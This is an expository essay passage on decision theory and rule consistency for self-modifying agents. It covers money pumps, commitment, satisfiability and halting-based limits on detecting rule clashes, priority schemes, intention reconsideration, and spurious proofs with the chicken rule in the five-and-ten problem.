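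Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, so he would blame the lender's loss on its preferences rather than on its disregard for the past. Petersen draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of case, because the lender can keep its incomplete preferences and still avoid the loss. They disagree about whether a loss that an agent's preferences merely *allow* counts against those preferences. The field is no worse than the torn boat by the lender's own standards, so the lender loses nothing by following Petersen's rule and refusing the second swap. But this doesn't show that a lender without the rule makes a mistake by accepting it. Wlodek Rabinowicz makes a similar point about resolute choice in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a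 time and so doesn't require resoluteness.

A self-modifying agent can avoid part of this dispute. Before the first swap, the whole boat is still available, and even a separable lender can see that a policy containing Petersen's rule excludes the worst result. It can adopt that policy for reasons that concern only the future. Later, when its successor holds the field, the successor has no positive reason to remove the rule, because it doesn't prefer the torn boat. Irene's case is harder, because at dinner she does prefer to drop the plan.

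### Where a past decision gets its authority

*Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (Ferrero, 2006) begins with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. When he next has the opportunity, he finds that the resolution is now only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. A further puzzle is that anyone who can bind himself just by deciding can release himself just as easily.

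Ferrero imagines a lecturer who decides today to spill some ink in tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk, hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink, which is an extreme precommitment, or simply decide today and spill the ink tomorrow because she decided to. If she relies on the pill, she won't be choosing at all tomorrow, and if she relies on the killer, she will be acting on a threat unrelated to the lecture. She acts on the original merits of the plan only in the third case. Ferrero thinks an account of decisions should explain that case without turning it into one of the others.

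*Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010) argues that a past decision saves work by giving the agent a reason to stop weighing the options and act as decided. This reason holds only while the agent is entitled to believe that a fresh look would lead to the same conclusion. A lender that studied a borrower's accounts last week can lend to him today without studying them again. If it hears that he has lost his job, it can no longer rely on the earlier decision.

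A defender of separability could largely accept this kind of authority, since the past decision serves as stored evidence about the present merits. For the same reason, it offers little help to Irene if a fresh look at dinner really would favour abandoning the diet. Ferrero is also doubtful about decisions that merely pick one of several equally good options, since picking again is not irrational if the original pick was arbitrary. Petersen's rule is compatible with this. It allows the lender that arbitrarily chose the field to swap it back for the whole boat whenever it can, and excludes only the torn boat.

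Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. She prefers a general pattern of one glass to one of two, and adopts a policy of having one. Every evening, she briefly prefers to have a second glass *just this once*. Bratman gives two arguments that it can be rational for her to refuse.

One concerns which of her attitudes represent where she stands. People live and act over long periods, and Bratman thinks that the attitudes that organise a person's life over time better represent where that person stands. Her policy organises her life in this way, while her wish for a second glass concerns only the present occasion.

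The other starts from the usefulness of plans, which help people coordinate with others and with their own later actions (and, Bratman holds elsewhere, narrow down which new options to consider). Plans can do this only if people don't constantly revise them, so there is a presumption in favour of a policy already adopted. But Bratman concedes that a clear present preference normally overrides this presumption, and that sticking to the policy regardless would be "policy worship". The wine drinker is an exception because she knows she will later regret the second glass if she takes it and be glad if she refuses.

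*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates the same puzzle with a television series. Someone plans to watch one episode during a coffee break, then wants to watch another. If he resists, he seems to do better by his own standards, without having to use any device to restrain himself.

Bratman's argument from regret applies only to passing temptations. His verdict on Irene would depend on her values the following day, but Piper's table gives them only for the morning and at dinner. On his argument, she has a reason to keep to the diet if she would wake up sorry to have abandoned it, but not if her views on dieting have changed for good. Likewise, the argument gives a lender no reason to go on refusing defaulted partners if it has permanently changed its mind about them.

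The argument is also weaker for an agent that can rewrite its own preferences. The wine drinker cannot change her future regret, but an agent that could remove its own would pass Bratman's test whichever glass it chose, unless it had an independent reason not to change its later attitudes.

### Losses that memory does not prevent

Some agents lose without disregarding any past choice. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

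Suppose she has a cup with one lump and knows that she will get up to three offers, which stop once she accepts one. The first is to pay a penny to keep her cup, the second is to swap it for a cup with two lumps, and the third is to swap it for a cup with three. If she refuses all three, she keeps her cup for free.

She works backwards from the third offer, where she would take three lumps over one. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to three lumps, and she prefers two, so she would accept it. Refusing the first would lead to two lumps, and she would rather have one lump and be a penny poorer, so she pays the penny for a cup that was already hers.

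She has full foresight and loses the penny at her first choice, when there is no earlier choice to remember. She pays because her preferences are cyclic and she can't count on herself to refuse the later offers. If she could resolve to refuse all three offers and stick to it, she would keep the penny, but she would have to act against her preferences at the last offer.

Ignorance can also produce a loss. Petersen considers an agent that chooses one branch of a tree and only then learns that the other branch led to something better. The lender might accept a boat rather than a field to settle a debt, then hear the next day that the borrower would have let it exchange the field for a larger boat. An agent with a complete ranking and a perfect memory could make the same mistake, because it would have known no more than the lender did when it chose.

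## Checking whether two rules exclude each other

Rules C and D both fit the lender's record but conflict when a stranger offers security. The lender can't discover this from that record, so it has to compare the rules with each other.

Two rules $r$ and $s$ are exclusive, so that no single policy can satisfy both, if some possible observation $o$ appears in both with different actions:

$$(o, a) \in r, \quad (o, b) \in s, \quad a \neq b.$$

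This check is the record test with a second rule in place of the record. Two self-modifying actions in Demski and colleagues' model can conflict in the same way if they would force different actions into the policy for the same observation.

### Clashes that can and cannot happen

Whether C and D exclude each other depends on which observations are possible. Suppose the law forbids strangers to pledge property. The lender then never meets a stranger with security, so D never applies, and refusing every stranger satisfies both rules. The lender can accept conflicting rules if its list of possible borrowers omits a real case, or reject compatible ones if the list includes impossible cases.

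Software engineers make a similar distinction for SLEEC, a language for writing social, legal and ethical rules for machines such as care robots. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that", with exceptions that begin with "unless". *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking these rules, says that a rule has a *vacuous conflict* if applying it always leads to a violation of some rule, and a *situational conflict* if applying it does so in at least one situation that can arise.

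By these definitions, D has a vacuous conflict, since under C the lender must refuse every borrower D covers. C has only a situational conflict, because the lender can still use it to refuse strangers without security. The lender could therefore drop D without losing anything it could have used alongside C, but if it dropped C, it would lose its rule for strangers without security.

Situational conflicts are easy to overlook. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires a robot to notify a caregiver and another prevents it from doing so. The rules conflict when the assessed risk is high and the user asks the robot to stop monitoring vital signs, asks for privacy, and does not consent to an alert. A designer who tested these conditions one at a time would probably miss the conflict.

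The agent's past actions also affect which situations can arise. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) counts a situation as feasible only if the history before it breaks none of the rules. Suppose the lender adds to C the rule "once I have lent to one stranger, I lend to all of them". If the lender has never lent to a stranger, the added rule will never apply as long as it obeys C. But if it lent to a stranger last year, before C took effect, the rules will conflict as soon as the next stranger arrives.

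The policy-based definition is stricter. It makes these two rules exclusive either way, because a policy also assigns actions to observations that the lender could reach only by breaking a rule. This definition is safer for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Tables and formulas

When both rules are finite tables, the lender can go through them line by line. There are four types of borrower, so four comparisons settle whether C and D clash. But tables soon become too long to write. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a borrower allow

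$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

different observations, or about a billion. Sileno, Boer and Van Engers, in *A Constructivist Approach to Rule Bases*, note the same growth when they study how to add a rule to an existing set: with $N$ relevant factors, a full table has to cover $2^N$ situations.

People avoid the table by stating a condition. Suppose the lender considers these two rules:

- E: lend to anyone who has a job or a guarantor.
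- F: refuse anyone who is under 21 and has no job.

They clash over a borrower under 21 who has no job but does have a guarantor. In general, if one rule requires a loan under condition $\varphi$ and another requires a refusal under condition $\psi$, they clash exactly when some possible borrower meets both. If a formula $K$ describes which borrowers are possible, the lender has to find out whether

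$$\varphi \land \psi \land K$$

can be true. If nobody under 21 can have a guarantor, $K$ excludes the borrower over whom E and F clash, and the two rules are compatible.

The *satisfiability problem* is to determine whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. A lender can quickly check whether a particular borrower meets both conditions, but it is harder to find such a borrower or establish that there is none. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into satisfiability. A method that was fast for every formula would therefore also solve many scheduling and packing problems quickly. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

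This describes the worst case. Programs called SAT solvers often solve formulas with many thousands of variables but fail on some much smaller ones. A lender with 30 facts to consider would rarely have to check a billion cases, but it couldn't count on a quick answer as the number of facts grew.

### Rules that refer to time

A rule can also depend on what happened earlier or require something to happen later. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* gives an example where one rule requires a robot to open a curtain within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, with the curtain still closed, another rule forbids the robot from opening it for the next 30 minutes, which is all the time left. The robot could have satisfied both rules by opening the curtain straight away.

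To find clashes like this one, the search has to cover whole histories, not just a list of borrowers or situations. The clash may come long after the event that causes it. In an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), a rule that starts to apply at hour 2 leads to a clash over an event that must occur between hours 5 and 11.

Formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a standard language for such rules, can include "next", "always" and "until". Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in the 1980s that satisfiability for this language is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and most researchers believe it includes harder ones too.

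A binary counter shows where the extra difficulty comes from. A few short rules can make 30 switches count up in binary, one step per day, starting with every switch off. If two lending rules clash only when every switch is on, they first clash after about a billion days, and even someone who knew about the clash could hardly write out the history leading to it.

The LEGOS-SLEEC tool translates timed rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true. The solver may return a history that fits the formulas or a proof that none exists. The tool can find redundant rules the same way. A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it, which means they cannot all be true together with its negation. The tool also checks for insufficient sets of rules, which an agent could obey while still doing something undesirable, even if the rules never conflict.

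### Rules written as programs

Everitt and colleagues suggested using programs to name the policies that a self-modifying agent can switch to. If a rule can be any program, no general method can tell whether two rules clash, because such a method could also be used to determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

Let $M$ be any program that runs without input. Number the lender's future cases 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider two rules:

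- G: lend in every case.
- H: in case $n$, run $M$ for $n$ steps. Refuse if $M$ has halted by then, and otherwise lend.

The lender can always work out what each rule requires, since applying H takes at most $n$ steps of $M$. If $M$ halts at step $k$, H requires a refusal in case $k$ and every later case, where G requires a loan. If $M$ never halts, H requires a loan in every case, just as G does. So G and H clash if and only if $M$ halts. A general method for detecting clashes could therefore determine, for any program $M$, whether it halts.

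No such method exists, which follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose somebody had a program that always predicted correctly whether a given program halts. They could then write a second program that applies the predictor to its own code. This second program would run forever if predicted to halt, and halt if predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

The lender can still search for clashes by working out what G and H require in case 1, then in case 2, and so on. If there is a clash, it will eventually find it. But if it has found none after a million cases, it has learned only that $M$ does not halt within a million steps. For example, if $M$ searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one, the lender would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture to be sure that G and H never clash. Mathematicians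 have worked on that conjecture since 1742.

The result concerns a method that works for every pair of rules, and many particular pairs, such as G and "refuse everyone", are easy to check. It also depends on an unlimited supply of cases. A lender that expects to retire after 10,000 borrowers could check them all, but an agent that remembers everything keeps meeting new observations, so it can't rely on its list of cases ending.

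### Clashes among three or more commitments

If every rule assigns a single action to each observation it covers, the lender only needs to compare the rules two at a time. If no two rules assign different actions to the same observation, the lender can merge them all into one table and choose any action for the observations that no rule covers.

Many commitments fix less than that. Suppose the lender promises Ada, Ben and Cleo one sack of seed each on Friday, but has only two sacks in stock. The promise to Ada doesn't determine what else the lender does on Friday. Let $x_A$ be 1 if Ada gets her sack and 0 if she doesn't, and define $x_B$ and $x_C$ in the same way for Ben and Cleo. The stock requires that

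$$x_A + x_B + x_C \leq 2.$$

The lender can keep any two of the promises, so every comparison of two promises finds them compatible. It can't keep all three.

Checking the whole set at once would reveal the problem, but not which promise to break. With 30 promises, there are again about a billion selections that the lender might keep. The lender only has to count if every promise is for one sack, but when the promises differ in size and importance, choosing the best selection is the *knapsack problem*, which in the worst case is at least as hard as satisfiability.

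In *GROVE*, Leask describes a Mars rover that detects another rock on its way to collect several. It has to work out whether all the rocks will fit in its container and, if not, which one to leave behind. Leask's model compares the possible ways of carrying out all the rover's plans together. There may be too many to compare, so a bounded version samples some of them. Leask states conditions under which the bounded version still commits to a rational choice, but a sample can miss the best one.

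### Simpler rules and rankings

The lender could make clashes easier to find by limiting what its rules may contain. Suppose every condition must be a list of requirements, such as "has a job, has never defaulted and is over 21". Two lists then overlap unless one requires something that the other rules out. As long as every combination of facts is possible, the lender can check this very quickly. But a condition that contains "or" needs several lists, and sometimes an enormous number even if the condition is short.

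The lender could also rewrite an old rule whenever it adopts a new one. If it changes C to "refuse every stranger who offers no security", C and D are compatible. Sileno and colleagues call a set of rules in this form *constraint-based*. With such a set, the lender can tell when a rule applies by reading that rule alone, but adopting a new rule may mean rewriting many old ones.

In a *priority-based* set, the lender leaves C as it is and ranks D above it. This makes new rules easy to add, but to know what C requires in practice, the lender must also read the rules ranked above it. Sileno and colleagues give procedures for converting each form into the other. To convert a ranked set, for instance, they go down the list and exclude from each rule the cases where a higher rule requires the opposite.

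If the lender ranks its rules, it doesn't need to check them for clashes in advance, because it can follow the highest-ranked rule that applies. But it no longer keeps both commitments as it made them, since Rule C has become "refuse every stranger, unless a higher rule requires a loan".

Rankings can also deal with joint clashes. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) describes an agent that works down a ranked list of goals. It keeps each goal that is consistent with what it knows and with the goals it has already kept. If the lender ranks its promises in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo, it keeps the first two and sets Cleo's aside. Cleo's promise stays on the list as an inactive goal, so the lender will give her a sack if Ada cancels.

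Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent that wants, in order of priority, to always be rich, to get a PhD and to always be happy. It knows the PhD is incompatible with each of the other goals, so it pursues wealth and happiness. If it learned that wealth was impossible, it would pursue the PhD and give up happiness, even though its chances of happiness had not changed.

A strict ranking also lets one goal outweigh any number of lower ones. If Ada's promise were for two sacks, the lender would have to disappoint both Ben and Cleo, however important their promises were together. Khan and Lespérance describe their agent as maximising its utility, but this is true only if each goal's utility exceeds the combined utility of all lower goals.

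Criado, Black and Luck, in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, object to rankings of rules that designers fix in advance. In their example, a program assigns a university's web pages to a slow server or a fast one. A general rule forbids the fast server, but another requires it when the slow one is under maintenance, and a third forbids both servers during a security threat. They argue that ranking rules in pairs doesn't make clear which group of rules to obey when several clash at once. Designers may also be unable to foresee every situation.

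Their alternative is to rank groups of rules as needed, by how well each group coheres with the agent's current beliefs and desires. The agent can then respond to circumstances its designers did not anticipate. But even ten rules form 1,024 groups. The ranking also changes with the agent's beliefs, so people will find it harder to predict which rule the agent will break.

### Letting the newest rule win

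Under the legal principle of *lex posterior*, a newer law prevails over an older one when the two conflict. *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs* (Leite and Slota, 2021) surveys attempts to give computers a similar principle. An answer-set program is a list of if-then rules from which a computer works out which statements hold, and an update is a later list of rules.

Deleting the old rule often removes too much. In one of Leite and Slota's examples, a regulation lets institutions sign small contracts without a public offer. A later regulation bars publicly funded foundations from doing this if they have not filed last year's tax return. The old regulation should still apply to all other institutions.

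Many of the methods in the survey therefore use the *causal rejection principle*, which sets aside a rule only when a newer rule directly contradicts it. In *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues require both rules to apply to the case and have opposite conclusions. Suppose the lender has the rule "lend to clean partners", knows that Ada is one, and then adopts "do not lend to Ada". It sets the old rule aside for Ada and keeps lending to other clean partners.

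The method also has to update whatever depended on the rejected statement. Leite and Slota describe an agent that goes to a restaurant if it has money and goes home if it doesn't. It believes it has money, then learns it has been robbed. An early method that changed as few facts as possible removed the fact that the agent had money but left it on its way to the restaurant. Under causal rejection, the agent rejects only the statement that it has money, applies its other rules again, and goes home.

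These methods can go wrong in surprising ways. Suppose the lender adopts three statements on successive days:

1. Ada is creditworthy.
2. Ada is not creditworthy.
3. If Ada is creditworthy, then she is creditworthy.

The third statement is true whatever Ada is like, so it should change nothing. But in Eiter and colleagues' version, a rejected rule can't reject other rules. If the lender supposes that Ada is creditworthy, the third statement applies and rejects the second. The second can then no longer reject the first, so the first supports the supposition. The lender ends up with two acceptable conclusions about Ada instead of one. Leite and Slota report that only one of the methods they formally compare is unaffected by empty statements like this.

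Another method in the survey chooses which old rules to keep based on what was true before the update, so it can miss conflicts involving rules that had no effect then. Suppose the lender's old rules are to lend to Ada if the fair is in town and to lend to Ben if the fair is in town. The fair is away, so neither rule has any effect. The lender then learns that the fair has arrived and adopts the rule "if I lend to Ben, I do not lend to Ada". This method keeps all three rules and finds no consistent outcome. Causal rejection drops the old rule about Ada because the new rule directly contradicts it, so the lender lends only to Ben.

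Causal rejection compares conclusions two at a time. None of the three promises is the opposite of another, so it would not detect the clash over the seed. To detect it, the lender would have to add rules about the stock, such as "if I give sacks to Ada and Ben, I do not give one to Cleo".

Causal rejection does not keep changes small either. Eiter and colleagues show that it can allow an outcome that rejects some rules even when another outcome would satisfy all of them. They define stricter versions that reject as few rules as possible, but these are harder to compute. The original method needs one search for an acceptable outcome, much as satisfiability does. The stricter versions need a second search inside the first to check that no other outcome rejects fewer rules.

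The lender also can't simply replace its old rules with a summary after each update. Leite and Slota explain that condensing a sequence of updates into one ordinary program is difficult if more updates will follow. The lender therefore needs to keep the superseded rules and the order in which it adopted them.

Newest-wins has a more basic drawback for commitments, because a lender committed to C can override it at any time by adopting a contradictory rule D. C guides the lender's loans only until then. If the lender wants C to limit its later rules, it has to check them against C before adopting them.

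### Screening new options against old plans

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an agent that checks whether new options fit the plans it has already settled on. They reasoned that thinking takes time, and the world may change while the agent thinks. The agent can save time by ignoring options that don't fit its plans.

In their design, a *compatibility filter* first checks every new option against the agent's existing plans. An option is compatible if the agent could carry it out together with all of those plans in a world where the agent's beliefs are true. The agent weighs compatible options against each other and normally ignores the rest.

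Plans that leave details open are easier to combine. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and also to buy a book. The plans clash if she has decided to pay for the book in cash, but they don't have to clash if she hasn't decided how to pay, since she could use a credit card. Similarly, a lender that has decided only to "be careful with strangers" could still adopt D, but one that has adopted C could not.

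The filter is useful only if it takes less work than the thinking it saves. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only for clashes that a computer can detect quickly, such as two activities that overlap in time. For an important class of such cases, the work grows only moderately with the number of activities. They also consider *leaky* filters, which let through some options that clash with the agent's plans, and *clogged* filters, which block some options that don't.

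Even an accurate filter would make an agent too rigid, because the agent made its plans without knowing everything that would happen. The design therefore includes a *filter override*, a list of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan when an incompatible option comes up. After reconsidering, the agent may still keep the old plan.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that arrives to repair a computer display and plans to install the new picture tube it has brought.

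| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result | Did this pay off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turns it up, at almost no cost | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, which is slightly better | No, the decision took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Installs the new tube as planned | No |
| A spare tube that is worse than its own | No | Installs its own tube | Yes |
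| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to assess | No | Installs its own tube | No |
| A spare tube that is slightly better but slow to assess | No | Installs its own tube | Yes |

No override can be right in all of these cases. To know in advance that reconsidering will help, Rosie would already have to know which option it would choose, and could choose it without reconsidering. Making Rosie less cautious where caution wastes time also makes it more likely to miss something worthwhile.

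Cariani argues for the same conclusion in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. The override has to take less computation than full deliberation, so it can only predict the result of deliberation imperfectly. Cariani discusses experiments by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes. Their agent reconsiders its target only when another hole is worth more than the current one by some fixed margin. With a margin of 5 points, an agent heading for a 10-point hole would ignore a 12-point hole but reconsider if it saw a 20-point one.

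Cariani reports other Tileworld experiments, in which David Kinny and Michael Georgeff varied how often the agent reconsidered. Agents that reconsidered only after they had finished did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. Cariani objects that points are too specific to Tileworld, and that comparing the overall desirability of two plans would take nearly as much effort as deliberating. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

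A filter also makes the outcome depend on the order in which options arrive, and only the override can correct this. If one lender adopts C first and another adopts D first, each will screen out the other's rule, even if both would have chosen the same rule by comparing C and D directly.

When rules are written as programs, the halting argument shows that no filter can always give an answer and never make a mistake, because such a filter would be a general method for detecting clashes. A lender that accepts any rule that passes a test on the first million cases may accept one that clashes with an existing rule on a later case. It therefore also needs a way to decide between rules when a clash appears, such as a ranking. If the lender instead accepts only rules that it can prove compatible within an hour, it will reject some harmless improvements.

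## Comparing rules when only one will be adopted

Once the lender knows that C and D clash, it can choose between them by working out what it would earn under each. In Everitt and colleagues' model, adopting a rule is an action like any other, so the lender has two actions to compare. But if the lender is a deterministic program, its code and observations already determine which rule it will adopt.

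Suppose the lender will adopt C. Then every statement that begins "if I adopt D" has a false premise and is true in classical logic, whether it ends with "I will make a profit" or "I will make a loss". Logicians call such statements *vacuously* true. The lender therefore can't choose between the rules by checking which of these statements are true.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. The lender would calculate its chance of a profit under D as

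$$P(\text{profit} \mid D) = \frac{P(\text{profit and } D)}{P(D)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it will adopt C, then $P(D) = 0$ and the fraction is undefined because its denominator is zero. If the agent has a little doubt, the fraction has a value, but that value may be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it does take that action, it has probably been damaged, so the calculation counts the damage against the action.

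### Newcomb's problem as a program

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) showed how a program with complete knowledge of its own code can still compare its options. His example was *Newcomb's problem*, published by Robert Nozick in 1969. A predictor offers someone two boxes. One box holds \$1,000. The other holds \$1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by their causal effects, recommends taking both.

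As a program, the problem looks roughly like this, where `agent()` returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both:

```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    million_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return million_box if choice == 1 else million_box + 1000
```

The predictor is never wrong because it runs the agent's own program. Everitt and colleagues' model leaves out anyone who inspects the agent's policy, so it does not cover this predictor.

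The agent can read the code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U". When the search ends, it picks the proved statement with the highest U and returns the matching A. The proofs can use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, since arithmetic can describe what programs do.

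Two of these statements have short proofs that don't depend on how `agent()` works. If `agent()` returns 1, the prediction is 1, the box holds a million and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, the box is empty and `world()` returns 1,000. The agent takes one box and gets the million.

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) shows that an agent can misjudge its options if it compares them by replacing every call to `agent()` with 1, then with 2. Suppose the predictor runs a different program, `agent2()`, which always gives the same answer as `agent()` but has very different code. Replacing the calls to `agent()` would then leave the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes would seem to add \$1,000 whatever the prediction was. An agent that searches for proofs may be able to prove that the two programs agree, and therefore that the prediction matches its choice. Nesov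 concludes that the agent should work out from the code what depends on its decision, rather than being given a list as part of the problem.

### Why the options look consistent

The agent takes one box, so "if I take both boxes, I get \$1,000" and "if I take both boxes, I get \$2,000,000" are both vacuously true. If the agent had proved the second statement, it would have taken both boxes. A reader's comment under Slepnev's post explains why the agent doesn't prove it.

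Suppose the agent proved two different outcomes for taking both boxes, such as \$1,000 and \$2,000. The program can't return both, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take both boxes. The agent could then prove that taking both boxes leads to any outcome, including a trillion dollars. It would take both boxes to get the trillion, and PA could prove that it does by following the program's run, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, and the agent has enough time left to complete these steps, it finds only one outcome for each action.

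The false premise does no harm as long as the agent can't prove it false. Nesov points out that the rejected option therefore looks like a description of a possible world, although it contradicts the facts. The statement about the option the agent takes is not vacuous, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on the statement.

The agent can't follow this argument itself to conclude that it will take one box, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency. An outsider who accepts that assumption can predict that the agent will take one box.

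The argument guarantees only the statement about the chosen action. Another comment on the same post considers a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An agent in this world relies on an adviser to estimate how likely such statements are. The adviser is almost certain that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2, it gets 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. The adviser misled the agent even though both statements are true, the first because the agent never took action 1.

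### The five-and-ten problem

The same thing can happen with proofs. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. For the lender, this could be a choice between keeping C, which earns \$5, and adopting D, which earns \$10.

*Embedded Agency* considers an agent that takes the \$5 if it can prove that doing so is better, and otherwise takes the \$10 by default. One sentence that would persuade it to take the \$5 is

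> P: If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get \$0.

P looks false, but PA can prove it if the agent searches for long enough:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find a proof.
2. It will then take the \$5 and get \$5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It will not take the \$10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
5. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, since they only describe what a program does. So PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
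6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the \$5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and P is true because the agent acted on it. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either. A lender that keeps C because it has proved that D would earn nothing never sees what D would have earned.

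The example is slightly rigged, since the agent looks for a reason to take the \$5 and treats the \$10 as the default. An agent that searched from the shortest proofs up and accepted the first ones it found about either bill would take the \$10, because the ordinary proofs are very short. This protection depends on how complicated the world is. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers a world that runs a long calculation before it pays out the \$10. The ordinary proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious one doesn't and stays about as short as before, so the agent might find the spurious proof first. If the calculation led to a payment of \$0 instead, the agent would be right to take the \$5, but its reason would still be spurious.

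Slepnev's agent gets a proof from another program and checks it before acting. The other program looks only for a proof that the \$5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The proof is valid, so checking it doesn't protect the agent. A lender has the same weakness if it lets a consultant propose new rules and accepts any proposal with a valid proof of its merits.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that for the failure to occur, the agent must know enough about its search order to infer from the existence of a proof that it will find the proof and act on it. His agent tests possible outcomes for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it begins with \$5 for the \$5 bill and \$0 for the \$10 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the \$10, it could prove every outcome for that bill, so it would record \$0, which it tests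 first, and take the \$5. By Löb's theorem, this conditional yields a proof that it doesn't take the \$10.

If the agent had started with \$20 for the \$10 bill, the same supposition would have made it record \$20 and take the \$10, so the argument would have failed.

### The chicken rule

Nesov worked out a remedy in 2011. Before the agent compares its options, it checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. This is the *chicken rule*, named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

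Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into an agent. The UDT of the title is *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the response that looks best from the agent's prior, before it takes its present observation into account. The agent follows three steps:

1. If the theory proves that I will not take some action, take it.
2. For each action, find an outcome that the theory proves would follow. If there is none for some action, give up.
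3. Take the action with the best outcome.

The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program halts and therefore whether any statement has a proof. With it, the agent doesn't need to limit the length of proofs.

In the five-and-ten problem, the theory proves that taking the \$10 yields \$10. If it also proved that taking the \$10 yields \$0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the \$10. By step 1, the agent would then take it, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory proves only truths, it proves only the correct outcome, and the agent takes the \$10. The argument from Löb's theorem also fails, because the agent can no longer show that P is true if it is provable. If P were provable, the agent would take the \$10 and get \$10, and P would be false.

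For an ordinary program without an oracle, assuming that the theory is consistent is enough. If the program took the \$10 after proving that it wouldn't, the theory could check each step of the run and prove that it did, which is a contradiction. The theory can't check the oracle's answers in this way, so Slepnev's proof needs the stronger assumption that everything the theory proves is true.

A lender with a sound theory never carries out the threat in step 1, because it never finds the proof that would trigger it. The rule is dangerous if the theory is inconsistent. A lender that assumes it always acts by rule A but remembers breaking that rule can prove anything, including that it will not give its whole vault to the next stranger. If it checks that action first, step 1 makes it give the vault away.

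The chicken rule also works badly with commitments. If the lender adopts C and adds "I never lend to strangers" to its theory as a fact about itself, it can prove that it won't lend to the next stranger, so the rule makes it lend. It could treat C as an instruction instead, but it still couldn't use its obedience to C as a premise when deciding what to do.

Benson-Tilsen has similar reservations, since the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. He adds that it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. Nevertheless, he proves that agents of his kind need something equivalent. If such an agent knows only which actions and outcomes are possible, the only search order that guarantees the best available action starts, for every action, with an outcome at least as good as any that can occur. A proof that the agent won't take some action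 would then make that action look unbeatable, and the agent would take it. Slepnev's 2010 agent had much the same protection, because it picked the highest outcome it could prove instead of the first one it proved.

### When the search has a limit

A real program has no halting oracle and must stop searching at some point. Its action can always be proved by writing out the whole run step by step, but this proof includes the search, so it is too long for the agent to find. The chicken rule therefore has to exclude only short proofs.

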